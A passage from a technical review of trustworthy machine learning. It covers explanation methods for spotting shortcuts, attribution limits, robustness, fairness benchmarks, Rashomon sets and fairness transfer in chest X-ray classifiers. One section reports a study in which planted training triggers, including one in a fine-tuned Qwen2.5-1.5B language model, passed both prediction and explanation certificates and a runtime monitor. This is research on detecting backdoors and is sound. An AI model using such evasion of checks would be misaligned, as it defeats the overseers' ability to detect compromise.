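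The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one of two groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw saliency maps made with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), the most influential training images, or concept scores from TCAV. A TCAV user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes. The method finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the concept, then measures how often moving in that direction raises the score of a class.

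The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV helped participants reject the shortcut network, and only after a warning. The ratings suggest that explanations had some effect even without a warning. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores then rated the shortcut network one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily use a network that its reviewers were unsure about. The participants were also judging dog breeds, so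 we can't tell from the results how radiologists would do with X-rays.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing how well very different kinds of explanation do this.

### Why an unsuspected shortcut is harder to find

If someone suspects that a detector relies on the letters on an X-ray, a single experiment can show whether it does. The experimenter changes only the letters and compares the effect on the detector's output with the effect of random changes of the same size. An explanation adds little beyond a reason to run the experiment.

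A person who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut has to find it from the map, and several things can go wrong. The image they inspect may not contain the shortcut. They may look at the map for the wrong class, since a tag that indicates "before puberty" may hardly affect the score for "adult". A map also shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. If a detector uses the sharpness of the whole image, its map may mark the lungs, just as a radiologist would hope. Finally, the person may not recognise that a marked feature is medically irrelevant.

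Testing every possible shortcut is impractical. An image divided into 50 regions has 1,225 pairs of regions to alter as well as each region alone, and sharpness and contrast are not confined to any one region. If someone tests 100 harmless features with a 5% false-positive rate, about five will look like shortcuts by chance.

Concept methods have a similar difficulty, because TCAV can test only concepts for which someone has supplied examples. In the planted-shortcut experiments, its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between the sound network and the one that relied on a tag. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks datasets instead of networks, using classifiers that each detect one named shortcut, so it can miss shortcuts that nobody has listed. It found that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images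 in COVIDx, an early COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Better attribution methods may not solve the problem, because Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and another popular method, SHAP. A method is complete if the attributions of all features add up to the model's score for the input minus its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

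Suppose a user wants to know whether the score changes when a feature moves within some range around its current value. Under the theorem's three conditions, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing from the attribution alone. The feature must be able to vary continuously around that value, the baseline must include values outside the range, and the possible models must include functions made of many straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do.

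"Random guessing" here means answering "it changes" at a fixed rate, whatever the model. Someone who gives that answer 30% of the time is right for 30% of the models where the score changes and 70% of those where it doesn't, so the two rates add up to 100%. If a rule uses only a complete and linear attribution, the two rates it can guarantee for every model of each kind add up to at most 100%.

For example, suppose the hospital marker is fully dark, the baseline is an image without a marker, and nothing else affects the score.

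| Model | Score as the marker darkens from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of slightly fading the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 0.9 at half dark, then stays there | 0.9 | None |
| B | Stays at 0 until half dark, then rises to 0.9 | 0.9 | Lowers the score |
| C | Rises to 0.9 at half dark, then falls back to 0 | 0 | Raises the score |

Models A and B have the same attribution but behave differently, and model C is sensitive to the marker even though its attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions can also fail on average, in theory for a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

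Their definition of Integrated Gradients allows averaging over many baselines, so it includes the Expected Gradients method that DeGrave and colleagues used. DeGrave and colleagues preferred such methods partly because they are guaranteed to mark important pixels and not unimportant ones. Model C shows that this guarantee doesn't hold if "important" means that a moderate change would alter the score.

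Some attributions remain useful despite the theorem. Attributions are correct in a linear model such as the toy detector, and the ordinary gradient is correct for very small changes in any differentiable model. In models A and B, the attribution of 0.9 correctly gives the effect of removing the marker entirely. But attributions no longer give the effect of removing each feature when features interact. If a model gives a score of 1 only when the shadow and the marker are both present, removing either one lowers the score by 1, but the two attributions must add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving an attribution to the group as a whole.

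Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed, as the marker swap did. This method gives reliable answers about a feature, but the user still has to choose which feature to test.

### Robust networks and readable gradients

Some researchers think that robust training can make explanations better. Ordinary networks often have gradients that look like noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues, found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people recognise, and described this as an unexpected benefit. The gradient is exactly how a network responds to tiny changes in its input, so the clearer picture reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. If a robust detector relied on a letter in the corner of the X-ray,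 the letter might stand out in its gradient map instead of disappearing in noise.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the effect. Take a classifier that multiplies an input x by weights z, adds up the results, and decides by whether the sum is positive. Its gradient is z, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is

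|x · z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between x and z)|.

For the input (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 3, while weights of (3, 4) give 5, the largest possible. The classifier is therefore most robust at an input when its gradient points in the same direction as the input, so its saliency map looks like the image. Neural networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues could prove only upper limits on their robustness, with extra terms that may be large. In their experiments on ImageNet, saliency maps looked more like the images as robustness increased, but for handwritten digits the resemblance levelled off.

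They also warn against equating this resemblance with interpretability. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 the gradients became more meaningful as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then less meaningful as it increased further.

A readable gradient also does not show that the network uses the right features. In the toy training data, the shadow and the marker always occur together. The most robust linear model weights them equally, with the score 0.5 × L + 0.5 × M. Its certified radius for the training patients is 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the original toy model, and its gradient points in the same direction as the X-ray of an ill patient. But half of the score comes from the marker. An ill patient at a hospital without markers scores exactly 0.5, so the model cannot tell whether that patient is ill. These experiments also do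 not test whether clearer gradients help people discover a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for important decisions, developers should use models that people can follow rather than rely on explanations added afterwards. The argument is strong because a separate explanation can differ from the model, as the maps of random networks did, whereas a simple model is its own explanation. Anyone who reads 0.1 × L + 0.9 × M can see that it gives the marker nine times the weight of the shadow, without needing a saliency map or already suspecting the marker.

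*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The paper adds that this rule would make black boxes rare in such decisions, which is probably true because it is hard to prove that no comparable interpretable model exists. But the rule does not establish that one exists for each task. For X-rays, someone would have to build an interpretable model and compare it with the alternatives.

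Images are difficult because single pixels have no fixed meaning. A model can be a short sum of features such as "shadow on the lung", but some program has to find the shadow in the pixels, and if that program is a neural network, it can use shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on 1,024 features that a network had learned from ordinary photographs. It lost as much performance on external X-rays as the more complicated detectors did. Reading all 1,024 weights wouldn't have explained the model, because people wouldn't have known what the features meant.

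Even when every feature has a clear name, someone must know whether the model is justified in using it. A reader cannot tell from the toy model's formula whether the marker is meaningless or, as in world B earlier, records a positive blood test. To tell which, the reader needs to know how the hospital produces its images.

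## Experiments that measure several of the properties on the same models

Most of the studies so far measured one or two properties, each on its own models and data, so they cannot show whether a single model can be accurate, robust, fair and explainable at once. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measure some property besides performance on the main task. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve that property, but only 48 papers examined how the attempt affected other measures, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results.

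### Four kinds of model on eight datasets

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Singh, Varshney and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these properties together. They trained four kinds of model on each of eight datasets about people: logistic regression, a simple neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors). The datasets ranged in size from 303 heart patients to 1.1 million US mortgage applications. The others covered household poverty in Mexico, income (the Adult dataset), bank marketing, bank accounts in East Africa, medical spending and credit.

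To test distribution shift, the researchers split every dataset except the heart data by some attribute and trained the models on one part only. For example, they trained the models that predict bank-account ownership on data from Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, then tested them on data from Uganda.

They measured fairness by disparate impact, which is the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, so 1 means equal rates. They generated explanations with LIME, which queries the model on altered copies of a record and fits a weighted sum of the features to the predictions. They scored LIME's faithfulness as the correlation between the importance it gave each feature and that feature's effect on the model's confidence. Their measure of adversarial robustness was the average smallest change an attack needed to alter the prediction.

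| Measure | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Best on seven of eight datasets | Good on most | Fairly low | Usually low |
| Faithfulness of LIME | Often in the bottom two | Usually second | Usually best | Usually worst |
| Resistance to attack | Among the best | Among the best | Fairly low | Often worst |

No model did well on every measure. Gradient boosting was both accurate and resistant to attack, but resistance and faithful explanations often did not occur together. Logistic regression, for example, had the best explanations but was easy to attack. The random forest came closest to doing well on all three measures in the table. The accuracy results also depended on how accuracy was defined. Gradient boosting was usually among the worst models on Singh and colleagues' "balanced accuracy", which averages the share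 of positive predictions that are correct and the share of negative predictions that are correct.

Fairness varied too much between datasets to rank the models by it. On the mortgage data, disparate impact was 0.95 for gradient boosting and 0.25 for logistic regression. The lenders' decisions in the training data had a disparate impact of 0.91, so logistic regression's decisions were far more unequal than the ones it learned from.

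Under distribution shift, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% for some models on the Mexican, East African and bank-marketing datasets. Fairness and resistance to attack usually fell considerably, while the faithfulness of explanations fell only slightly. The random forest and gradient boosting models lost the most resistance to attack.

Singh and colleagues also tried to reduce unfairness by reweighing the training records so that group and outcome were unrelated. In the East African data, 14.6% of all people but 11.1% of women had a bank account, so this method counts each woman with an account 14.6 / 11.1 = 1.32 times. Reweighing made every kind of model much fairer, though random forests improved least. Accuracy usually fell a little, and resistance to attack also tended to fall, sometimes markedly.

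The rankings are tentative. Each run used only 50 records to test explanations and 20 to test attacks, and the shifted part of the credit dataset had 37 people. LIME's explanations are weighted sums, which suit logistic regression. An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest harmful change, so the tree-based models may look robust partly because the attack worked poorly on them.

### Nine qualities of 326 image classifiers

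In a much larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers. Most of the qualities improved together. More accurate networks usually had smaller differences between classes and kept more of their accuracy under attack. But resistance to attack had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches and silhouettes. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding for ImageNetV2.

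Hesse and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with modified versions. The table's two middle columns give accuracy on altered or unfamiliar pictures as a share of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Class balance is higher when a network treats the object classes more equally.

| Modification | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept under attack | Share kept on unfamiliar kinds of picture | Class balance |
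|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% | 60% → 63% | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Vision-language model | 81% → 74% | 18% → 10% | 56% → 100% | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| B-cos network | 77% → 75% | 7% → 2% | 56% → 46% | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Qualities that go together across hundreds of networks can still conflict when a developer changes one network. Larger training datasets improved most qualities, which helps to explain why they go together. Adversarial training improved resistance to attack but reduced accuracy and class balance, and its small gain on unfamiliar pictures was not statistically significant. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, did far better on unfamiliar pictures and on class balance but were easier to attack.

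Explainability was not among the nine qualities, because measuring it depends on the explanation method. The B-cos networks still provide some evidence about it, since they are designed to be easier to interpret by making their weights align with the input. They did worse on every measure in the table. Robust networks often have gradients that resemble the image, but these results suggest that building in such a resemblance does not make a network robust.

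*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) offers a reason for these mixed results. Like the earlier formula with S(x), it treats robustness and fairness as requirements that a model's answer stay the same under different kinds of change. Explainability requires the answer to respond to some features and ignore others. A training method can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting another.

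### Two models that no test on the old data can tell apart

A comparison can reveal only differences that show up on its test data. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, preprint, August 2026) states this limitation as a theorem. The theorem covers every measure calculated from the inputs, the correct labels and a model's outputs on the data used for certification, including accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches the frequency of correct answers) and conformal coverage. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and coverage is how often the set contains the correct label.

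According to the theorem, two models can have the same results on all such measures even though their internal explanations are very different and one does much worse in use. The proof adds a feature that is always zero in the certification data, and the models differ only in their weight on that feature.

Suppose u is a test result, either +1 or −1, and v is the feature that is always zero during certification. The reliable model computes 2u, the compromised one computes 2u + 8v, and a positive score means "ill".

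| u | v | Reliable model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 2, ill | 2, ill |
| −1 | 0 | −2, healthy | −2, healthy |
| +1 | 1 | 2, ill | 10, ill |
| −1 | 1 | −2, healthy | 6, ill |

Only the upper two rows occur during certification. If half of the patients are ill and u is right about 90% of both the ill and the healthy, both models have an accuracy of 90%. Suppose that once the models are in use, v is 1 for half of the patients, whether they are ill or not. The compromised model calls all of these patients ill and is right about half of them, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, while the reliable model's accuracy stays at 90%.

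Shakhovska and colleagues measure an explanation's fidelity by comparing the model's weights, or its sensitivity to each feature, with a reference vector. Fidelity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. When the reference is the reliable model's weights, (2, 0), the compromised model's weights, (2, 8), have a fidelity of 2 / √(2² + 8²) = 0.24, and the reliable model's have a fidelity of 1.

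The paper's own demonstration used artificial data and a planted weight of 8. The two models made identical predictions during certification, but fidelity fell from 1 to below 0.19, and accuracy in use was 82% for one model and 41% for the other. A second theorem covers features that vary slightly instead of staying at exactly zero. In that case, the measures of prediction differ by a small amount.

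### What the theorem implies for real models

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that such a pair exists, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary training does not increase the weight on a feature that is always zero, and the usual penalty on large weights would push it to zero. The pair becomes more realistic if an attacker contaminates the training data with a trigger that is absent from the certification data.

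The weight of 8 also causes both the explanation gap and the out-of-distribution gap here. It changes the explanation and produces the errors in use, but makes no difference in any case in the certification data. This resembles the earlier example of two worlds that produce the same training data, except that here two models fit the same data. The theorem therefore gives no independent evidence that unfaithful explanations and failures on new data usually occur together.

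Anyone who can query the compromised model could also find this fault without reading its weights, by setting v to 1 and seeing the score rise by 8. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a closed commercial system against such failures before it is in use. But those constraints exclude, by definition, tests on inputs outside the certification data. The advantage of reading a linear model's weights is that the auditor does not have to guess which feature to try.

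This advantage can disappear in a neural network. Suppose the compromised model instead computes 2u + 8 × max(0, v − 0.5). Near v = 0, a small change in v has no effect, so the sensitivities are (2, 0) and fidelity is a perfect 1. At v = 1, the score still rises by 4 and the model calls every such patient ill. Neither certificate would reveal the problem on the old data.

The fidelity score also depends on units. If v takes the value 1,000 in use instead of 1, a weight of 0.008 causes exactly the same errors, but fidelity is above 0.9999. Developers often avoid this problem by dividing each feature by its spread, but this doesn't work for a feature that is always zero, because its spread is also zero.

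An "explanation" here is a list of sensitivities, which need not make sense to a person. A high score means only that the list resembles the reference model's list. If the reference is the toy X-ray model, which gives the shadow a weight of 0.1 and the marker a weight of 0.9, then that model has perfect fidelity. A corrected model with the weights reversed would score 0.22 and fail.

### The competence envelope under four kinds of stress

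Shakhovska and colleagues propose requiring both kinds of certificate. The "competence envelope" is the set of operating conditions in which predictions and explanations both stay within stated limits. In the main experiments, coverage had to be at least 0.88 and explanation drift (1 minus fidelity) at most 0.20.

The experiments used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war and 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. A linear model predicted from the text which messages people would forward often and which posts would get many votes. The table shows the Telegram results for each kind of stress.

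| Stress | Test | Coverage | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Messages from May instead of January | 0.93 → 0.82, fails | Hardly changes |
| Scarce data | 300 training messages instead of 4,000 | 0.91 at 300, passes | 0.13 → 0.33, fails |
| Contamination | Rare cue planted in up to 80% of one class's training messages | 0.90, passes | 0.10 → 0.18, passes |
| Limited computing | 70% of the model's weights removed | 0.88, passes | 0.26, fails |

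The results for time and scarce data were similar on Reddit, so each certificate does catch problems that the other misses. When Shakhovska and colleagues combined scarce data with wrong labels, the effects on the error rate were roughly additive, contrary to their other conjecture that stresses would make each other worse.

Contamination is the most important test because it comes closest to the theorem. When attackers added the planted cue to a message, the model predicted heavy forwarding 88% of the time, compared with 28% without contamination. Its accuracy on matching test data rose from 73% to 89%. Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that explanation drift increased with the attack's success, but the drift never exceeded their own limit of 0.20. The model would therefore have received both certificates even though an attacker could control most of its answers.

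Shakhovska and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, after further training on the Telegram task. A planted trigger phrase eventually worked on almost every message, and neither coverage nor the explanation check revealed it. The explanation check used only clean texts, in which the phrase never appeared. They report this as a limit of their method. The language model's explanations were also unstable, with drift of at least 0.20 for every training set size.

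Neither certificate covers fairness, since an overall coverage of 90% can hide a much lower coverage in one group.

### A monitor that needs no labels

After a model enters use, the correct answers may stay unknown for months. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore built a runtime monitor, which checks whether conditions are still acceptable while the model is in use. It combines three signals that need no labels: how easily a classifier can tell new inputs from old ones, how far the explanations have drifted, and how uncertain the predictions are. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) had already proposed monitoring through feature attributions.

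The error rate rose from 13% to 35% on Telegram and from 15% to 35% on Reddit. The monitor's rank correlation with the error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, where 1 would mean that it put the periods in the right order. Each correlation is based on only five values, one for each year from 2019 to 2023, so 0.90 means that two neighbouring ranks were swapped. Any signal that rose every year would also do well if errors kept rising. According to the paper's summary, the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead, but this test compares it with errors in the same period, up to four years after training.

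The monitor also helped decide when the model should not answer. When the model answered only the 70% of inputs that the monitor rated safest, its error fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit. The 28% reduction given in the summary matches the Reddit result when the model declines half of the posts, which lowers the error to 23%. A hospital or bank would need someone else to handle the declined cases.

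Another experiment combined a model of the Reddit posts' text with a model of data about their authors and communities. When the text input failed, weighting each model by its confidence gave an error of 45%, no better than a plain average, because the text model remained confident. Weighting by a signal that included drift reduced the error to 31%.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Explanation drift is not always a fault, because models with very different weights can perform equally well. Researchers call the collection of nearly best models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is a model's error, often with a penalty for complexity, the set contains every model f for which

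L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε.

If there is no penalty, the lowest error is 20%, and ε is two percentage points, then every model with an error of up to 22% is in the set. In the toy X-ray example, the scores 0.1 × L + 0.9 × M, 0.5 × L + 0.5 × M and 0.9 × L + 0.1 × M classify every training patient correctly, so all three are in the set.

A developer could therefore search the Rashomon set for a model that also meets other aims, with little loss of accuracy. *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, a 2025 conference paper, tested this with sparse decision trees, which have few branches, on tabular data from high-stakes settings. Across seven measures, the set almost always contained a tree that did at least as well as methods designed for a single aim, such as fairness or robustness.

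According to Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the earlier work evaluated each property separately, so it does not establish that one tree has them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trees meet a fairness target and 50 meet a robustness target. If the properties are unrelated, two or three trees should meet both targets. The number could be 50 if the properties share a cause, or zero if they conflict.

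Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues ask in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* whether developers must look for a fair model deliberately or can pick any good one. In this example, an arbitrary choice would meet the fairness target only one time in twenty.

Hsu and colleagues studied the whole set of models. A single sparse model is easy to attack because changing one or a few features may alter its answer. But an organisation that detects an attack can switch to another model in the set without retraining. Switching helps only if the models disagree on the attacked inputs. If an attack raises one tree's error to 60%, a tree that disagrees with it on 10% of those inputs still has an error of at least 50%. In their experiments, the more a tree's answers differed from the best tree's, the better it usually withstood attacks on the best tree.

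They also proved that the set remains useful under small distribution shifts that leave the right answer for each input unchanged, because every model within ε/2 of the best stays within ε of the new best. For ε = 2 percentage points, however, the theorem covers only shifts that change the probability of any kind of input by at most about half a percentage point. A shift from 5% to 60% night-time photographs is far larger. A model can also remain close to the best while every model, including the best, becomes less accurate.

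The main tension Hsu and colleagues found is with privacy, because one sparse tree reveals little about its training data but several different trees reveal more. They trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately when the trees differed more, but these differences also help against adversarial attacks. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set of models inside the organisation and publishing only a few. Switching models can also complicate explanations, because the new model may reject the same loan applicant for a different reason.

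Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that finding the whole set takes immense memory and computing time, even for sparse trees. Their approximation is much faster and usually recovers almost all of the set.

Even a complete Rashomon set, which contains all the equally good models, might not include a fair one. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the unfulfilled promises of Rashomon sets partly to structural biases that make all these models rate some qualified people as risky. Other causes it identifies are poor methods for sampling the set and the usual practice of always selecting the people with the lowest predicted risk.

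Developers also need data on which the models behave differently. They cannot use the old hospital's records to choose among the three toy X-ray models, because all three give the same answers on those records.

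## Chest X-ray classifiers moved to other hospitals

Records from other hospitals could tell the three toy models apart, and public collections of chest X-rays allow the same kind of test on real networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six collections to test whether a classifier that treats groups of patients equally at one hospital still does so at another. The results for COVID-19 detectors had already shown that accuracy can fall after such a move, but not which patients are affected.

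The networks learned to recognise effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding" (no signs of disease). The table gives the share of images with each label.

| Collection | Place | Images | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
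| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, one for each combination of the four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then used the other five collections as new hospitals.

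The fairness gap is the difference between two groups of patients in the rate of the error that leaves a sick patient untreated. This error is a false negative for the three diseases and a false positive for "no finding", because the model then labels an ill patient healthy. The groups compared are patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, Black and white patients, women and men, and Black women and white men.

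### Reading a patient's age from a disease classifier

Networks can tell a patient's self-reported race, sex and age from an X-ray much better than radiologists can. A network that looks for disease may therefore use signs of age or race in place of signs of illness, which researchers call a demographic shortcut. Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information each disease classifier encodes:

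1. Remove the network's last layer, which leaves the list of numbers that it computes from each X-ray before giving its answer.
2. Freeze the rest of the network so that it learns nothing new.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the patient's group from those numbers.
4. Measure the AUC of this prediction on other patients. A value of 0.5 means that the numbers reveal nothing about the group.

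A network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose a classifier computes two numbers, L for a shadow on the lung and B for bone density, and its score is 1 × L + 0 × B. A logistic regression could estimate the patient's age from B, although B has no effect on the score.

The disease classifiers strongly encoded all four attributes, and their fairness gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. These correlations would be expected if the networks used demographic shortcuts, but they don't prove it. The researchers compared finished models. They did not alter the signs of age or race in an X-ray, the way DeGrave and colleagues altered the letters. Some other difference between the models,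 such as how long they trained, could raise both the encoding and the gap.

Differences in how often groups were ill explained only part of the gaps. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test images so that every combination of age and race had the same share of ill patients, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

The size of the problem depends on the type of image. In photographs of the eye, the gap for retinopathy (damage to the retina) between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80 was 43 points, while the gaps in skin images were below two points.

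### Closing the gaps at the original hospital

Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, produced a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for cardiomegaly. Yang and colleagues compared it with five other methods. ReSample trains the network more often on images from underrepresented groups. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. DANN adds a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's internal numbers, and trains the classifier to make those predictions fail. CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without the disease. The fifth method averages the network's weights over the course of training and is not designed specifically for fairness.

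GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed the cardiomegaly gap in Boston with nearly the same AUC as ordinary training, but some other measures became worse. Among the models for "no finding", those with a smaller age gap usually had a larger difference in calibration between the age groups (correlation −0.85). A predicted probability of 30% could then correspond to different actual rates of "no finding" in young and old patients.

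### GroupDRO and the worst mixture of patients

GroupDRO rests on an exact connection between fairness and robustness. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of groups and ask how badly a model could do if the proportions changed. Let L(g) be the model's average loss on group g, and let q(g) be that group's share of a new population. Then

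max over all q of Σ q(g) × L(g) = max over all g of L(g).

If the losses of three groups are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average loss over any mixture of the groups is at most 0.3, and it reaches 0.3 when everyone belongs to the third group. Minimizing the loss of the worst-off group is therefore the same task as minimizing the average loss under the worst possible change in the mixture.

The method does not directly minimise the fairness gap. It treats error rates of 5% and 20% as better than 21% and 21%, because the worst-off group does slightly better with the first pair. It also fails if the network fits its training data perfectly, since every group then has zero loss and none is worse off than another. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early.

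The tests included Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blond men. The table gives the accuracy on new images for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| GroupDRO | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
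| GroupDRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, neither method could fit every image. Ordinary training kept average accuracy high but made more errors on the rarest group, while GroupDRO limited the errors on that group. On CelebA, average accuracy was only slightly lower with the penalised GroupDRO (93.5%) than with plain ordinary training (94.8%).

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which did not test chest X-rays, is less favourable. It compared GroupDRO and other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. On five of seven datasets, GroupDRO lowered accuracy for both groups, though usually by less than a point on average. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on faces or skin images, so Tan and colleagues suspect that a link between birds and backgrounds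 is easier to correct than differences between groups of people.

### Fairness that did not carry over

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, for every combination of label and attribute. Fairness transferred less reliably. For each of the 16 combinations, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and on the new data. It was negative in five, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

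To see where a new gap comes from, they split it into parts. For women and men,

new gap = old gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate.

One model trained at Stanford to recognise "no finding" wrongly classified ill patients as healthy at nearly the same rate for women and men there, with a gap of only 0.1 points. On the Boston images, this rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

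These results show a limit of GroupDRO, whose worst case covers only new mixtures of the groups in the training data. A group might be "young patients with cardiomegaly". If another hospital saw the same kinds of patients in different proportions, a model with a fixed threshold would miss the same share of ill patients in each age group as before, so the gap between young and old would not change. A new gap at a fixed threshold therefore means that something changed within the groups, such as the X-ray machines, the severity of the disease or the way the hospital labels its images.

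One could still call this unfairness a worst-case distribution shift if the possible shifts include changes within each group. A developer could add "young patients with cardiomegaly in Hanoi" as a separate group, but GroupDRO would then need labelled X-rays from Hanoi. Ben-David and colleagues' bound also requires information about the new setting.

The threshold may also explain part of the failure. Yang and colleagues set it separately for each dataset, at the value with the highest F1 score, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of ill patients found. Suppose a model's scores for ill patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for old patients and on 1 for young ones. With a threshold of 1, the model misses 16% of the old and 50% of the young, a gap of 34 points. Lowering the threshold to 0, with the same model and patients,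 reduces the misses to 2% and 16% and the gap to 14 points.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that thresholds also matter for rare findings. Which patients with rare findings scored below the threshold did not depend only on whether GroupDRO was used, and choosing a suitable threshold could reduce the number missed in some groups.

### How a change in prevalence breaks fairness

A model can also become unfair because a disease is more common in one group at the new hospital. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a formula that connects the prevalence p, the two error rates and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are correct:

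FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting alarms. Among N people, the model raises N × p × (1 − FNR) correct alarms and N × (1 − p) × FPR false ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false alarms to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Solving for FPR gives the formula.

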